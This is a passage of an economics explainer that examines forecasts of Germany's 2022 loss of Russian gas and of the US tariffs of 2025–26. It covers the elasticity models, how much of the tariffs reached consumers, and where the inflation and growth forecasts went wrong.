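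When σ is zero, the economy must use inputs in fixed proportions, and output is the smaller of G and X. A 30% cut in gas then lowers output by 30%, however little firms spent on gas before the cut, because the workers and machines that depended on the missing gas are idle.

Suppose instead that σ is 0.1 and gas accounts for 1% of spending. A 30% cut lowers G to 0.7, while X stays at 1. The exponent r is −9, so

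Y = (0.01 × 0.7^(−9) + 0.99)^(−1/9) = (0.248 + 0.99)^(−1/9) = 0.977

Output falls by 2.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other elasticities and for a smaller cut.

| σ | Output loss, 20% less gas | Output loss, 30% less gas | Gas share of spending, 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |

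Moll and colleagues stress the second row, where a tiny elasticity lowers the loss from 20% to 2.7% when gas is cut by 20%. But this benefit shrinks quickly as the cut gets larger. With 30% less gas, the loss is 11.3% at an elasticity of 0.05 and 2.3% at 0.1. Those two losses are almost as far apart as the two sides of the German debate, and no economist could have measured the elasticity that precisely in March 2022.

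Bachmann and colleagues chose an elasticity of 0.1 partly because it looked cautious compared with earlier estimates. Earlier studies had found that a 1% rise in the gas price lowers gas use by about 0.18% in the short run, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.18 in this model. The economists admitted, however, that such estimates are a poor guide to very large changes.

Their other reason was that lower elasticities imply absurd prices. In the formula, each 1% fall in gas relative to other inputs raises the relative price of gas by about 1/σ per cent, or about 10% when the elasticity, σ, is 0.1. Gas therefore takes up a growing share of spending as its supply falls. With 30% less gas, that share would reach 90% at an elasticity of 0.05. At an elasticity of zero, it would reach 100% and wages would fall to zero.

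This argument is good evidence against a fixed recipe for the whole economy, but weaker evidence against a forecast of a deep recession, because the formula assumes that prices can rise freely and that all workers and machines stay in use. If the government rations gas or firms lay off workers, output can fall a long way without gas taking up most of spending. The economist James Hamilton wrote in a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues that this kind of analysis could be said to rule out a recession by assumption.

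### Following the shortage along production chains

The detailed model, by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, includes the feared chain reaction. It covers 40 countries and a rest-of-world group, each with 30 industries, and links the industries through input-output tables of domestic and foreign purchases. Each industry can partly replace one input with another, and elasticities determine how easily. If German glass becomes scarce, bottle makers can import glass, so they effectively import the gas used to make it.

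Bachmann and colleagues simulated an EU-wide stop to all imports from Russia and assumed that workers and machines could not move between industries. The loss was 0.19% of national expenditure, which is total spending by households, firms and the government on consumption and investment. When they cut the two most important elasticities to 0.05, the loss rose only to 0.26%. These figures are probably too low for a gas shortage, because the model groups gas with electricity and water in one industry and leaves out the limited capacity of pipelines and terminals.

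A more useful result is a formula that works without tracing any of the chains. As in the earlier example of a scarce fuel, it multiplies the cut by the average share of spending over the decline:

change in national expenditure ≈ s × g + ½ × Δs × g

Here g is the change in gas imports, s is gas imports' share of national expenditure before the cut, and Δs is the rise in that share. If gas is a bottleneck anywhere in the economy, perhaps for a medicine several steps down the supply chain, the price of gas jumps and Δs is large, so Δs summarizes how much the economy depends on the missing gas.

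Moll and colleagues illustrate the formula with a 30% cut and a share that quadruples from 1.2 to 4.8%, averaging 3% over the decline. Because g is a logarithmic change, a 30% cut is −0.36, and the loss is about 1.1%. This version assumes that exports do not change, so it leaves out the consumption Germans lose if the country has to export more to pay for expensive gas.

### What happened when the gas stopped

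Russia cut flows through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity in June 2022, then to about 20%, and to zero on 31 August. Moll and colleagues compared July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of 2019 to 2021 and found that the lost Russian gas equalled 41% of previous consumption. Extra gas from other countries replaced 33 percentage points of this, with almost half coming from Norway and most of the rest shipped as liquefied gas. Germany also put an extra 10% into storage, so consumption had to fall by 20%.

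| Gas use, July to March (TWh) | 2019–21 average | 2022–23 | Change | Expected in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | −26% | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | −17% | −16% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | −2% | −45% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | −20% | −25% |

The last column comes from a second paper, which many of the same economists wrote shortly before Russian gas deliveries stopped completely. Its forecasts were very accurate for industry and households but badly wrong for power stations. Power stations needed almost as much gas as before because many French nuclear reactors were out of service, a drought had reduced hydroelectric power, and Germany had closed three of its own reactors.

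The original estimate of a 30% shortage was much more accurate than the assumptions behind it. Other suppliers provided more than six times as much extra gas as the economists had assumed, and power stations saved almost no gas. With the actual 20% cut, the economists' simpler model would have predicted a loss of only 0.7%. The surprise about imports is a response error if the forecast includes how gas traders would respond to the loss of Russian supplies, which the economists misjudged. It is a condition error if the forecast is only the result of their production function, because the size of the shortage was an input to that function.

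Industrial output fell proportionally less than gas use. Energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, metals and paper, produced almost 20% less than in early 2022, but output in the rest of industry declined only slightly. BASF made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, in Germany and more at its plants abroad. It had told investors in April 2022 that it could cut its gas use by half without stopping production. The chain reaction did not happen, which is strong evidence against the fixed-recipe view of the whole economy.

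There is much less evidence that individual plants could produce the same amount with less gas. Moll and colleagues had no figures for gas use in each industry. If the chemical industry's gas use fell by about the same percentage as its output, its factories were still using about as much gas per tonne of chemicals, and the economy adapted by importing chemicals.

### How much output Germany lost

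German GDP grew by 1.9% in 2022, but it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then hardly changed for three quarters. Prognos could only have been right if the economy would otherwise have grown by more than 12% in a year, which is not credible. GDP growth alone cannot settle the smaller disagreement. A loss of 3% over those four quarters implies that GDP would have grown by about 2.6% without the cut-off, and a loss of 4% implies about 3.6%. Either is possible for an economy still recovering from the pandemic.

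Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls be Optimal?*, put the one-year loss at 4% of GDP. That is above the Bachmann team's range and near the bottom of Krebs's own 2022 estimates. But it measures the cost of the whole energy crisis, while Bachmann's team estimated the cost of losing Russian supplies when energy was already expensive. Gas prices had risen from below €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to almost €150 in December 2021. Krebs and Weber's figure could therefore be right without contradicting the Bachmann team's forecast.

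*Sudden Stop* (2024), a statistical study, supports the lower estimates. It separates changes in gas supply from changes in demand and finds that both had large, lasting effects on prices but tended to have only moderate effects on output. It attributes the 2022 price spike partly to Germany's rush to fill its storage.

The drop in energy-intensive production offers another rough check. These industries make up 16.4% of industrial output, and manufacturing is about a quarter of the economy, so a 20% fall in their output lowers GDP by about 0.8%. This estimate leaves out effects shared by all industries, such as weaker consumer spending. Moll and colleagues think omitting such effects was probably the biggest gap in the original forecast, and they found no convincing way to measure them. Two later models that included them estimated losses of just under 3% and up to 3.4%.

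The outcome also allows a rough estimate of the elasticity. Gas use fell by 20%, while spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to a peak of about 4%. In the production function, these figures imply an elasticity of about 0.14, slightly above the 0.1 that the economists had assumed. With that elasticity, the output loss would be about 0.5%, but only if the function is otherwise accurate.

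Critics also point out that the German economy has been weak since then. Krebs and Weber calculate that in early 2024 GDP was 7% below its pre-pandemic trend and real wages were 10% below theirs. The GDP gap includes the effects of the pandemic, and Hamilton notes that output had stagnated since 2019, so most of the gap may have little to do with gas. The shortfall in real wages is a better objection to calling the costs manageable. When imported gas becomes more expensive, people can afford less even if factories produce as much as before, and GDP does not measure that loss.

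Lower output in the chemical industry is consistent with the argument about substitution, because replacing German ammonia with imports is one of the ways the economy was expected to adapt. But the original forecast covered only the first year. Krebs had warned of permanent damage, and the loss can outlast the shortage if plants close for good.

### How much depended on subsidies, weather and timing

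The government helped households and firms with their gas bills, but mostly avoided encouraging them to use more gas. From around the end of 2022, it paid each customer the difference between the market price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on 80% of their past consumption. A household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours and now faced a price of 25 cents received €1,040. It received the same amount if it turned the heating down, so it still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it did not use.

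Bachmann's team assumed support of this kind in their forecast, so it was not a reaction error for them. But they wrongly expected help from the central bank, which had no room for monetary stimulus because inflation was high. Subsidies may explain part of the error in more pessimistic forecasts that included a collapse in demand. Krebs and Weber think the government waited too long to introduce its scheme.

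Mild weather contributed less to Germany's gas savings in 2022 than many people believe. Moll and colleagues estimate that it explains 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours saved, or about 13%. Their baseline allows for the warming climate. The share would be about a fifth if 2022 were compared with the average of the previous decade.

The timing of the cutoff mattered more. The original forecast was for an immediate stop, but Germany received about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas from April to August 2022, about a tenth of the gas it normally uses in a year. At the end of the winter it had about 160 terawatt-hours left in storage. Moll and colleagues conclude that Germany could have managed without Russian gas from 1 April, because without those 100 terawatt-hours it would still have had 60 left, about a quarter of its storage capacity.

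This calculation shows that the gas would probably have lasted, but not how an earlier stop would have affected prices and output. The margin was also small. The same economists estimate that weather as cold as in 2021 would have added about 61 terawatt-hours to consumption, enough to empty the storage. They argue that people would have saved more gas if supplies had been lower. That is likely, but the savings would have had to come on top of the 20% cut Germany actually made.

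## The US tariffs of 2025: the size of the shock and its effect on prices

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and many economists forecast a clear rise in American prices. The tariffs raised prices, but by less than many of those forecasts implied. Condition error explains much of the difference, because importers paid only about half the official tariff rates. It is harder to say how well forecasters judged the response of firms and shops, partly because economists use "pass-through" for several different measurements.

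### More than 50 changes

*Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time* (Minton, Ray and Somale, 2026) lists 26 tariff changes between February and November 2025. Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, counts more than 50 in Trump's second term (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*). The table shows the main changes.

| Date | Change |
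|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | Extra tariffs of 20% on Chinese goods, 25% on Canadian and Mexican goods outside the regional trade agreement, and 25% on steel and aluminium |
| 2 April 2025 | Trump announces "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on nearly every country, with higher rates for about 60 |
| 9 April 2025 | The reciprocal tariff on China rises to 125%; on 14 May it falls to 10% |
| August 2025 | Higher country rates take effect after several postponements; trade deals then cap tariffs at about 15% for some partners |
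| November 2025 | The tariff on China falls by 10 points, and some foods become exempt |
| February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the emergency-powers tariffs; a temporary 10% surcharge replaces them |
| July 2026 | Tariffs of 10% and 12.5% on most imports replace the surcharge |
| November 2026 | The government proposes further tariffs on 14 economies |

Trump had imposed most of the country-wide tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Supreme Court said does not authorize tariffs. Tariffs on particular products, such as steel and cars, stayed in force because they are based on other laws. The temporary surcharge expired in July 2026, and Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* gives the rates that followed. The government justified the new tariffs by accusing trading partners of tolerating forced labour, and AP's *US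 tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026) describes objections from China, Japan and Australia.

In the latest round of proposed tariffs, the Office of the US Trade Representative accused 14 economies of building too much factory capacity. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that the tariffs can take effect only after a hearing on 25 January 2027. They would keep the 15% cap for the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland, but China's rate could reach 40% if its trade truce with Washington breaks down. York expects the new round to raise the average tariff from 12% to more than 14%, about where it was before the Supreme Court ruling.

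### Why importers paid less than the announced rates

Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, compared statutory and applied tariffs month by month across 19,000 products. The average statutory tariff peaked at 32.8% in April 2025 and was 27.4% in September, when the applied tariff was only 14.1%. In 2018 and 2019, the gap between the two never exceeded 1.7 percentage points.

Shipping delays caused part of the gap. The tariff on a shipment depends on when it set off, so goods already at sea are exempt from an increase. For British pumps that travelled by sea, the applied tariff in April was less than half the new 10% rate, but it caught up in May. For Japanese pumps, which reach the American east coast through the Panama Canal, the applied tariff did not catch up until June. A new gap opened in August, when the rate on Japanese goods rose to 15%.

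Exemptions lowered tariffs more for some countries and products than for others. The government left many semiconductors out of the reciprocal tariffs, so importers paid an average of 9% on semiconductors in September, against a statutory rate of 24%. Imports from Taiwan, a large semiconductor exporter, had a statutory rate of 28% and an applied rate of 8%.

Goods that meet the rules of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, also largely avoid the tariffs. Importers must file paperwork to prove that enough of a product's value comes from the three countries, and many didn't do so when ordinary tariffs were low. Importers claimed the exemption for less than 50% of Canadian and Mexican imports in 2024, but for nearly 90% in September 2025. This increase added about 2 points to the gap. Minton and colleagues think most of the firms that started claiming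 the exemption already met the rules and only had to document it.

Uneven enforcement and evasion account for the rest of the gap between the statutory and applied rates. Of the four causes, only shipping delays fade with time, so Gopinath and Neiman did not expect the applied rate to reach the statutory rate. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026) extends their figures to November 2025, when the statutory rate was still about 27% and the applied rate about 13%.

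The size of the gap depends on what counts as the statutory rate. Gopinath and Neiman used the highest rate charged on any shipment of a product from a given country and ignored the USMCA exemption. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, built their measure from the legal texts and treated most Canadian and Mexican trade as duty-free. Their average statutory rate peaked at about 16% in September 2025, not far above the 14.1% that Gopinath and Neiman found importers paying. Much of the gap that Gopinath and Neiman found therefore seems to come from exemptions in the rules, which forecasters could have allowed for once the government had published them.

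Estimates of the average tariff also depend on the import data used to weight them. Business Today's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4%* (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Fitch cut its estimate from 9.4% to 7.4% in July 2026. The new tariffs explained only 1 percentage point of the fall, and the other came from replacing 2024 import data with data for early 2026, when electronics that were largely free of tariffs made up more of American imports.

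### What the smaller tariff does to a forecast

If the tariff rate is half what was announced, the expected price rise is less than half as large, because prices respond to the increase from the previous rate. The Richmond Fed's *Tariffs Update*, published in April 2025 by a regional branch of the US central bank, put the average tariff in 2024 at 2.3%. By May 2025 the government's announcements implied a rate of 17.5%, but the Richmond Fed found that importers were paying 8.7%. The rate had therefore risen by 6.4 percentage points, rather than the 15.2 implied by the announcements.

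If each percentage point of tariff raises consumer prices by 0.1%, a forecaster who knew this exactly but assumed a 15-point increase in tariffs would have predicted a 1.5% rise in prices. With an actual increase of 6 points, prices would have risen by 0.6%. The whole miss would be condition error, because the forecaster was wrong only about the size of the tariff increase.

However, part of a shortfall in duties can be response error. If a Chinese part costs $100 and faces a 20% tariff, a buyer may switch to a duty-free Mexican part that costs $110. The government then collects no duty and the applied tariff falls to zero, but the buyer pays 10% more than before the tariff. The Richmond Fed's May figure includes such switching, since imports from China had fallen sharply. Gopinath and Neiman removed most of this effect by keeping 2024 import weights.

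The Budget Lab at Yale published some of the most widely quoted price estimates. In 2025 it estimated that consumers faced an effective tariff of 18%, which would raise prices by 1.3% in the short run and cost the average household $1,800 (reported by CFO Dive). In April 2026 it lowered its estimates and concluded that the 2025 tariffs had probably raised consumer prices by 0.5 to 1% (Pinner, 2026, *US Tariffs Hiked Consumer Prices By 0.5% To 1%, Report Says*).

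A rough calculation suggests that the smaller tariff explains slightly more of the revision than the fact that consumers bore only part of the cost. The earlier estimate was for an 18% tariff, 15.7 points above the 2024 average, so it implied a price rise of about 0.08% per point. The applied rate of 14.1% was only 11.8 points above that average, which would raise prices by 1%. The Budget Lab estimated that about 76% of tariff costs had reached consumers by the end of 2025, according to Econbrowser's *“Liberation Day” Plus One Year*. If the earlier estimate had assumed that consumers would bear the full cost, this lowers the rise to about 0.75%, the middle of the revised range.

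Forecasts that economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made in spring 2025 can be checked more directly. The economists used input-output tables to trace the effect of tariffs on consumer goods prices, and expected core inflation to rise by around 1 percentage point. Core inflation excludes food and energy, and the Federal Reserve usually measures it with the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Tariffs can’t explain rising goods inflation*, repeated the exercise with the tariffs importers had actually paid by December 2025, and the predicted effect fell to 0.5 points. Clark and McCracken recommend this kind of test, and the result suggests that condition error alone could have roughly doubled the original forecasts.

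### From the port to the shop

American importers paid nearly all of the tariffs. Gopinath and Neiman estimate that pass-through at the border was 94% in 2025, though they warn that the figure may fall as foreign exporters have more time to adjust. They found few groups of imports with low pass-through, but cite an IMF finding that Japanese carmakers cut their prices on shipments to the United States relative to their prices for other markets.

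Amiti and colleagues also estimate border pass-through at about 90%. They used almost 4.5 million observations of imports by product and country, and compared each 12-month change in price, including duty, with the change in the tariff. Importers can lower the average duty they pay by switching away from heavily taxed goods, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore relied on the part of each change in duty that the statutory rate predicted, because importers' choices don't affect that rate.

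They also studied two other ways the tariffs affected consumer prices, both through American manufacturers. Tariffs make imported inputs more expensive, and manufacturers in the average consumer-goods industry raised their prices by 2.6% when the tariff on their inputs rose by 10%. Tariffs also weaken competition by making rival imports more expensive, and manufacturers raised their prices by another 0.7% when those imports faced a 10% tariff.

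A 1% rise in suppliers' prices raised shop prices by 0.56%. Distribution, including shops' own costs and profits, accounts for roughly half of what consumers pay, so this is about what one would expect if shops raised their prices by the same dollar amount as their suppliers did.

Amiti and colleagues combined these steps to estimate that a 10% tariff on all imports would raise the prices of consumer goods other than oil products by 2.6% after a year, a pass-through of 26%. Higher prices for imported consumer goods contribute 1.7 percentage points, higher input costs 0.8 and weaker competition 0.2. The first effect comes almost immediately, while the other two roughly double between the sixth and twelfth months.

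The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5% to 4.4%. The part for input costs may also be somewhat too high. It implies that manufacturers raised prices by 1.44% for each 1% increase in their costs, although 1% is within the margin of error. Using 1% instead would lower the total from 2.6% to about 2.4%.

Prices of individual products show the direct effect more clearly. In *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2025) matched daily prices from major American retailers with each product's tariff and country of origin. Prices began rising in March 2025, and imported goods went up about twice as much as domestic ones. They estimated a pass-through of 20%, which they raised to 24% in a later version of the study. They calculated that the tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to the consumer price index (CPI) by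 September.

*The Slow Climb* (Hacıoğlu-Hoke, Malladi and Feler, 2026), which also used data on individual retail products, found that goods from China cost 8.5% more in December 2025 than a year earlier, and that at least 30% of the tariff on them had reached consumers. In both sets of data, prices rose gradually rather than all at once.

### Why 90%, 76% and 26% can all be right

A shirt that costs an importer $10 might sell for $27 in a shop. Goods subject to the tariffs sell for an average of 2.7 times their price at the border, according to Minton and colleagues. A 20% tariff on the shirt adds about $2.

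If the foreign maker lowers its price slightly, the importer might pay $11.80 including duty, up from $10. That is an 18% increase under a 20% tariff, so pass-through at the border is 90%. If the shop then raises its price from $27 to $28.50, the customer pays $1.50 of the $2 tariff, or 75%, and American firms absorb about 30 cents. But $1.50 is only 5.6% of the original shop price. Dividing that by the 20% tariff gives a pass-through of 28%.

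The last two percentages measure the same price rise in different ways. The Budget Lab's 76% is a share of the tariff's cost in dollars, while Cavallo and colleagues' 24% is the percentage rise in the shop price divided by the tariff rate. Even if the customer paid the full $2, pass-through by the second definition would be only 37%.

| Estimate | Price measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 90–94%, at the border | importers' price including duty, in per cent | tariff rate |
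| 76%, Budget Lab | extra cost to consumers, in dollars | tariff cost in dollars |
| about 100%, Minton and colleagues | rise in consumer prices, in dollars | tariff cost in dollars |
| 20–24%, Cavallo and colleagues | shop prices of imported goods, in per cent | tariff rate |
| 26%, Amiti and colleagues | prices of imported and domestic consumer goods together, in per cent | a uniform tariff on all imports |

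The 26% estimated by Amiti and colleagues is close to the Harvard figure partly by coincidence. It averages over all the goods in their sample, including American goods not directly subject to tariffs, and then adds the price increases by American manufacturers. Their figures are consistent only if imports, valued at the border, make up about a third of spending on these goods. With that share, a 10% tariff directly raises prices by 10 × 0.335 × 0.905 × 0.56 = 1.7%.

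The two estimates differ even when they use the same definition. On the dollar measure, Cavallo and colleagues' 24% corresponds to about 65%, while Minton and colleagues found 100%. Timing probably explains some of this gap, because Cavallo and colleagues' retail data ended in October 2025 and Minton and colleagues had data up to February 2026.

### How much the tariffs added to inflation

Minton and colleagues calculated how much the price of each of 59 categories of goods would rise if sellers passed on the tariffs in full. The predicted increase was close to zero for books and about 8% for some appliances and information equipment. They then tested whether prices had risen more in the categories with larger predicted increases. The difference was half as large as predicted after three months and matched the prediction after seven.

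From this they estimated that the tariffs had raised the prices of core goods by 3.1% by February 2026. Core goods make up about a quarter of the core PCE index, so the whole index was about 0.8% higher. The effect was large enough to explain all of the unusual inflation in core goods. Their prices rose by 2.3% in the year to February, whereas before the pandemic they had been falling by 0.7% per year.

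The 0.8% estimate has the missing intercept problem because it comes from comparing goods with one another. When Minton and colleagues stopped removing monthly price changes common to all goods, the estimated effect on core prices fell to 0.4%. Tariffs may have reduced households' spending power and so held down prices generally, in which case 0.4% is closer to the full effect. Alternatively, other events in 2025 may have held prices down, in which case 0.8% is the better estimate. Most of the difference between the two estimates appeared within a month of a tariff change, which is probably too fast for an effect through household spending. This favours the second explanation, but Minton and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

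Mehrotra and Waugh, of the Minneapolis Fed, were more sceptical in April 2026. They found that the categories that contributed most to inflation up to December 2025 often faced low tariffs, while new cars contributed little despite high predicted exposure. The categories in which prices rose about as much as predicted added at most 0.2 percentage points to core inflation.

In the July version of their paper, Amiti and colleagues replied that this comparison did not account for earlier price trends in each category, and that full pass-through takes about a year. Later data partly supported them. In August, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, found that inflation was by then higher for goods with higher tariffs. Clothing and footwear prices rose 3.5% in the year to July, compared with 0.3% in the year to December.

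Mehrotra and Waugh now estimated that tariffs were adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual core inflation. This conflicts less with the 0.8% estimate than it seems to, because the 0.8% is the total effect on the price level since early 2025, while annual inflation in July 2026 leaves out any price rises before July 2025.

The two teams disagree more clearly about electronics. Mehrotra and Waugh left video and information equipment out of their calculation because it had faced few tariffs and demand from the AI investment boom was driving up its prices. These prices rose by 12.2% in the year to July, whereas before the pandemic they had been falling by 6.5% a year. This added another 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, at least as much as the tariffs did. Minton and colleagues, who worked from the legal texts rather than duties paid, predicted one of their largest tariff effects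 for some of the same equipment. Their method may therefore have attributed to tariffs some of the price increases caused by the AI boom. When they used duties paid instead, their estimates were somewhat lower but still large.

### Whether the inflation warnings failed

American Compass, a think tank that supports tariffs, argues that the warnings were wrong. Its paper *The Tariff Tally* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose 2.6% in the year after the April announcement, no faster than in 2024. Core goods inflation slowed after peaking at 1.5% in August 2025, which American Compass takes as evidence of a small, one-time rise in prices. It also quotes Adam Posen, head of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who had called even a 10% global tariff "lunacy".

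Inflation did not surge, and any judgement has to start from a baseline. But the comparison with 2024 assumes that inflation would otherwise have stayed the same. If tariffs raised prices by 0.5 to 1%, as the Budget Lab now estimates, inflation without them would have been about 1.6 to 2.1%. Steady inflation is therefore compatible with a tariff effect as large as the better forecasts implied.

The effect is easier to see in goods prices, which American Compass itself says were falling in 2024. Amiti and colleagues find that prices for the goods in their sample rose 2% in the year to February 2026, and estimate that they would have fallen 0.2% without the tariffs. They call this counterfactual illustrative because it too assumes that the tariffs had no effect common to all goods. If the tariffs did hold down prices generally, American Compass is right that their total effect was small, but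 weaker spending would be part of the reason.

The Federal Reserve economists' models also predicted a temporary rise in inflation. A one-time tariff increase raises the price level and then stops adding to inflation. The slowdown after August 2025 therefore counts against warnings of an inflationary spiral, but it is weak evidence for or against a forecast of a one-time 1% rise in prices.

Other economists blame the forecasts' errors on the tariff rates they assumed. CEPR's *No, Economists Didn’t Get It Wrong On Trump’s Tariffs*, a reply to a newspaper column, argues that the tariffs Trump threatened on 2 April averaged well over 20% and never took effect. The average rate did stay below that level, but the Tax Foundation found that Canada, India and Brazil faced higher rates than Trump had threatened in April. It also found that China's rate under the emergency powers had fallen from a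 threatened 145% to 20% by November 2025.

American Compass also said in March 2026 that price increases were no longer building up. The later jump in clothing prices suggests that this claim was premature, although inflation across core goods was 2.3% in both February and July. Core PCE inflation reached 3.3% in July, its highest since 2023. Mehrotra and Waugh estimate that without tariffs it would still have been about one percentage point above the Federal Reserve's 2% target.

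## The US tariffs of 2025: growth, imports and the dollar

The tariff announcements of April 2025 also led economists to forecast much slower growth, and some banks to forecast a recession. In the Wall Street Journal's April survey, economists on average expected the American economy to grow by 0.8% over the year, down from 2% in January, but it grew by about 2%. Part of this miss is condition error, as with prices, but a boom in AI investment may also have hidden some of the damage from the tariffs.

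### The forecasts and the outcome

JPMorgan expected GDP to shrink by 0.3% over the year. Goldman Sachs forecast a recession on 9 April and withdrew the forecast about an hour later, after Trump suspended most of the reciprocal tariffs for 90 days. The IMF cut its forecast for US growth in 2025 from 2.7% to 1.8% and attributed only 0.4 percentage points of the cut to tariffs. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated the effect of the tariffs alone.

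| Forecast, April 2025 | Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal survey | growth from late 2024 to late 2025 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| JPMorgan | growth from late 2024 to late 2025 | −0.3% | 2.0% |
| IMF | average for 2025 against average for 2024 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Budget Lab | effect of the tariffs on growth in 2025 | −0.9 points | not directly observable |

The IMF's error looks small partly because the IMF forecast average output for 2025. That average depends a good deal on how fast the economy grew during 2024, before any of the tariffs, and a slowdown late in 2025 hardly affects it.

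The 2.1% figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP, which published it in early 2026. That September, BEA revised its data back to 2021, according to its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. The revision raised growth in the first quarter of 2025 from an annual rate of −0.6% to 0.1% and lowered growth in the fourth from 0.7% to 0.2%. The earlier rates are from Fox Business' *US economic growth revised lower in fourth quarter*, and the revised rates are from Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. These changes are too small to make the April forecasts accurate.

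Itskhoki (2026), in *Discussion of “Tariffs in 2025”*, multiplies the rise in the applied tariff, about 7.2 percentage points, by imports' share of GDP, 10.8%, to get a shock of about 0.8% of GDP. Brookings' *Four reasons Trump’s economic agenda hasn’t tanked the economy* puts the average tariff at 2.4% when Trump took office and 28.0% at its peak in April. Multiplying that increase by the same import share gives a shock of 2.8% of GDP, though imports would have shrunk under such a tariff. Anyone who took the April rates literally was expecting a shock more than three times as large as the actual one.

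### How a large tax becomes a small loss

The 0.8% is roughly what the tariffs cost importers, and most of it went to the US government. To estimate what the country as a whole gained or lost, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal first compared imports of the same product from countries facing different tariff increases. A tariff increase that added 1% to the duty-inclusive cost, such as a rise from zero to 1%, lowered the value of imports from the affected country by about 1.8% relative to the others.

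Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal used these comparisons to estimate the elasticities of a general equilibrium model, because the comparisons alone have the missing intercept problem. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.9 between countries selling the same product and 1.1 between imports and American goods, so buyers switch more readily from a Chinese shirt to a Vietnamese one than to an American one.

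Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal put the tariffs of December 2025 into a model that keeps workers and capital in their original industries and holds the trade deficit fixed. They ran it once with American producers' prices and foreign exporters' prices fixed, and once with both able to adjust. The table gives the effect on welfare as a percentage of GDP.

| Channel | Prices fixed | Prices adjust |
|---|---|---|
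| Higher import prices | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| Higher domestic prices | −1.69 | −5.01 |
| Higher wages and profits | +1.37 | +5.16 |
| Tariff revenue | +1.08 | +1.15 |
| Net effect | −0.13 | +0.10 |

The rows do not add up exactly because each channel is calculated without the others. In the first version, the tariff revenue and extra income offset nearly all of consumers' losses. The remaining loss, about $38 billion, comes from distorted choices, such as buying a worse or more expensive substitute to avoid the tariff. Domestic prices still rise in this version because services are not among the prices held fixed.

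In the second version, demand shifts towards American goods, which raises American wages and prices relative to those abroad. The two figures of about 5% largely reflect the same change, because the people who pay the higher prices as buyers also receive them as workers and owners. The country gains because foreigners also pay more for American exports.

For an individual household, the gross figures matter more than the net one. Someone who buys many taxed goods, works in an unprotected industry and gets no share of the revenue is clearly worse off. In the model, the government returns the revenue to households, which real governments may not do.

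The data do not show which version is right. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal applied the test that Adão and colleagues had used on the earlier trade war, and their main test rejected neither version. Producer and export prices also did not rise more in industries with larger tariff increases. But the model predicts only weak differences between industries, so the lack of a difference is poor evidence against a general rise in American prices.

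The range of −0.13 to +0.10% also understates the uncertainty. If workers can move between industries, the range becomes −0.50 to +0.28%. If every country had matched the American tariff increases, the United States would have lost 0.34% in the version where prices adjust.

The case for a small net gain is also weaker than it appears from the headline range, because tariffs could raise the real cost of paying foreigners who own American assets. Those assets are worth about 200% of US GDP. If tariffs raise American prices by 4.3% relative to foreign ones, as the second version predicts, and the assets return 4%, the extra cost is 2 × 0.04 × 0.043, or 0.34% of GDP a year. Subtracting it turns the gain of 0.10% into a loss of about 0.24%.

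### Welfare and output

Welfare in this model means what households can afford to consume, while the April 2025 forecasts were of output. The two can diverge, as they did in Germany when gas prices rose in 2022.

Real GDP rises by 1.3 to 1.5% in the model, but this figure is not comparable with official growth. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal divide total income by the prices of American tradeable goods, so higher rents or haircut prices can be counted as extra output. The model also has no unemployment, central bank or uncertainty, so it could not have produced a recession under any tariff. Its small welfare effect is therefore weak evidence on whether it was reasonable to forecast a recession.

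The recession forecasts depended on forces the model leaves out. Share prices fell sharply after the April announcement, and firms facing unpredictable tariffs had good reason to postpone investment. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal review models that include some of these forces and conclude that static models probably understate consumers' losses. In a study they cite by Baqaee and Malmberg, consumption falls at least twice as much when the capital stock can shrink as when it cannot. Another, by Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues, finds a real income loss of about 0.4% in the last year of a four-year trade war. Both studies simulate the April tariffs with foreign retaliation, a much harsher trade war than the one that followed.

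### The missing trade collapse

Imports rose in 2025, although tariffs this large should have reduced them. *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the AI boom, which led companies to buy large amounts of equipment for data centres.

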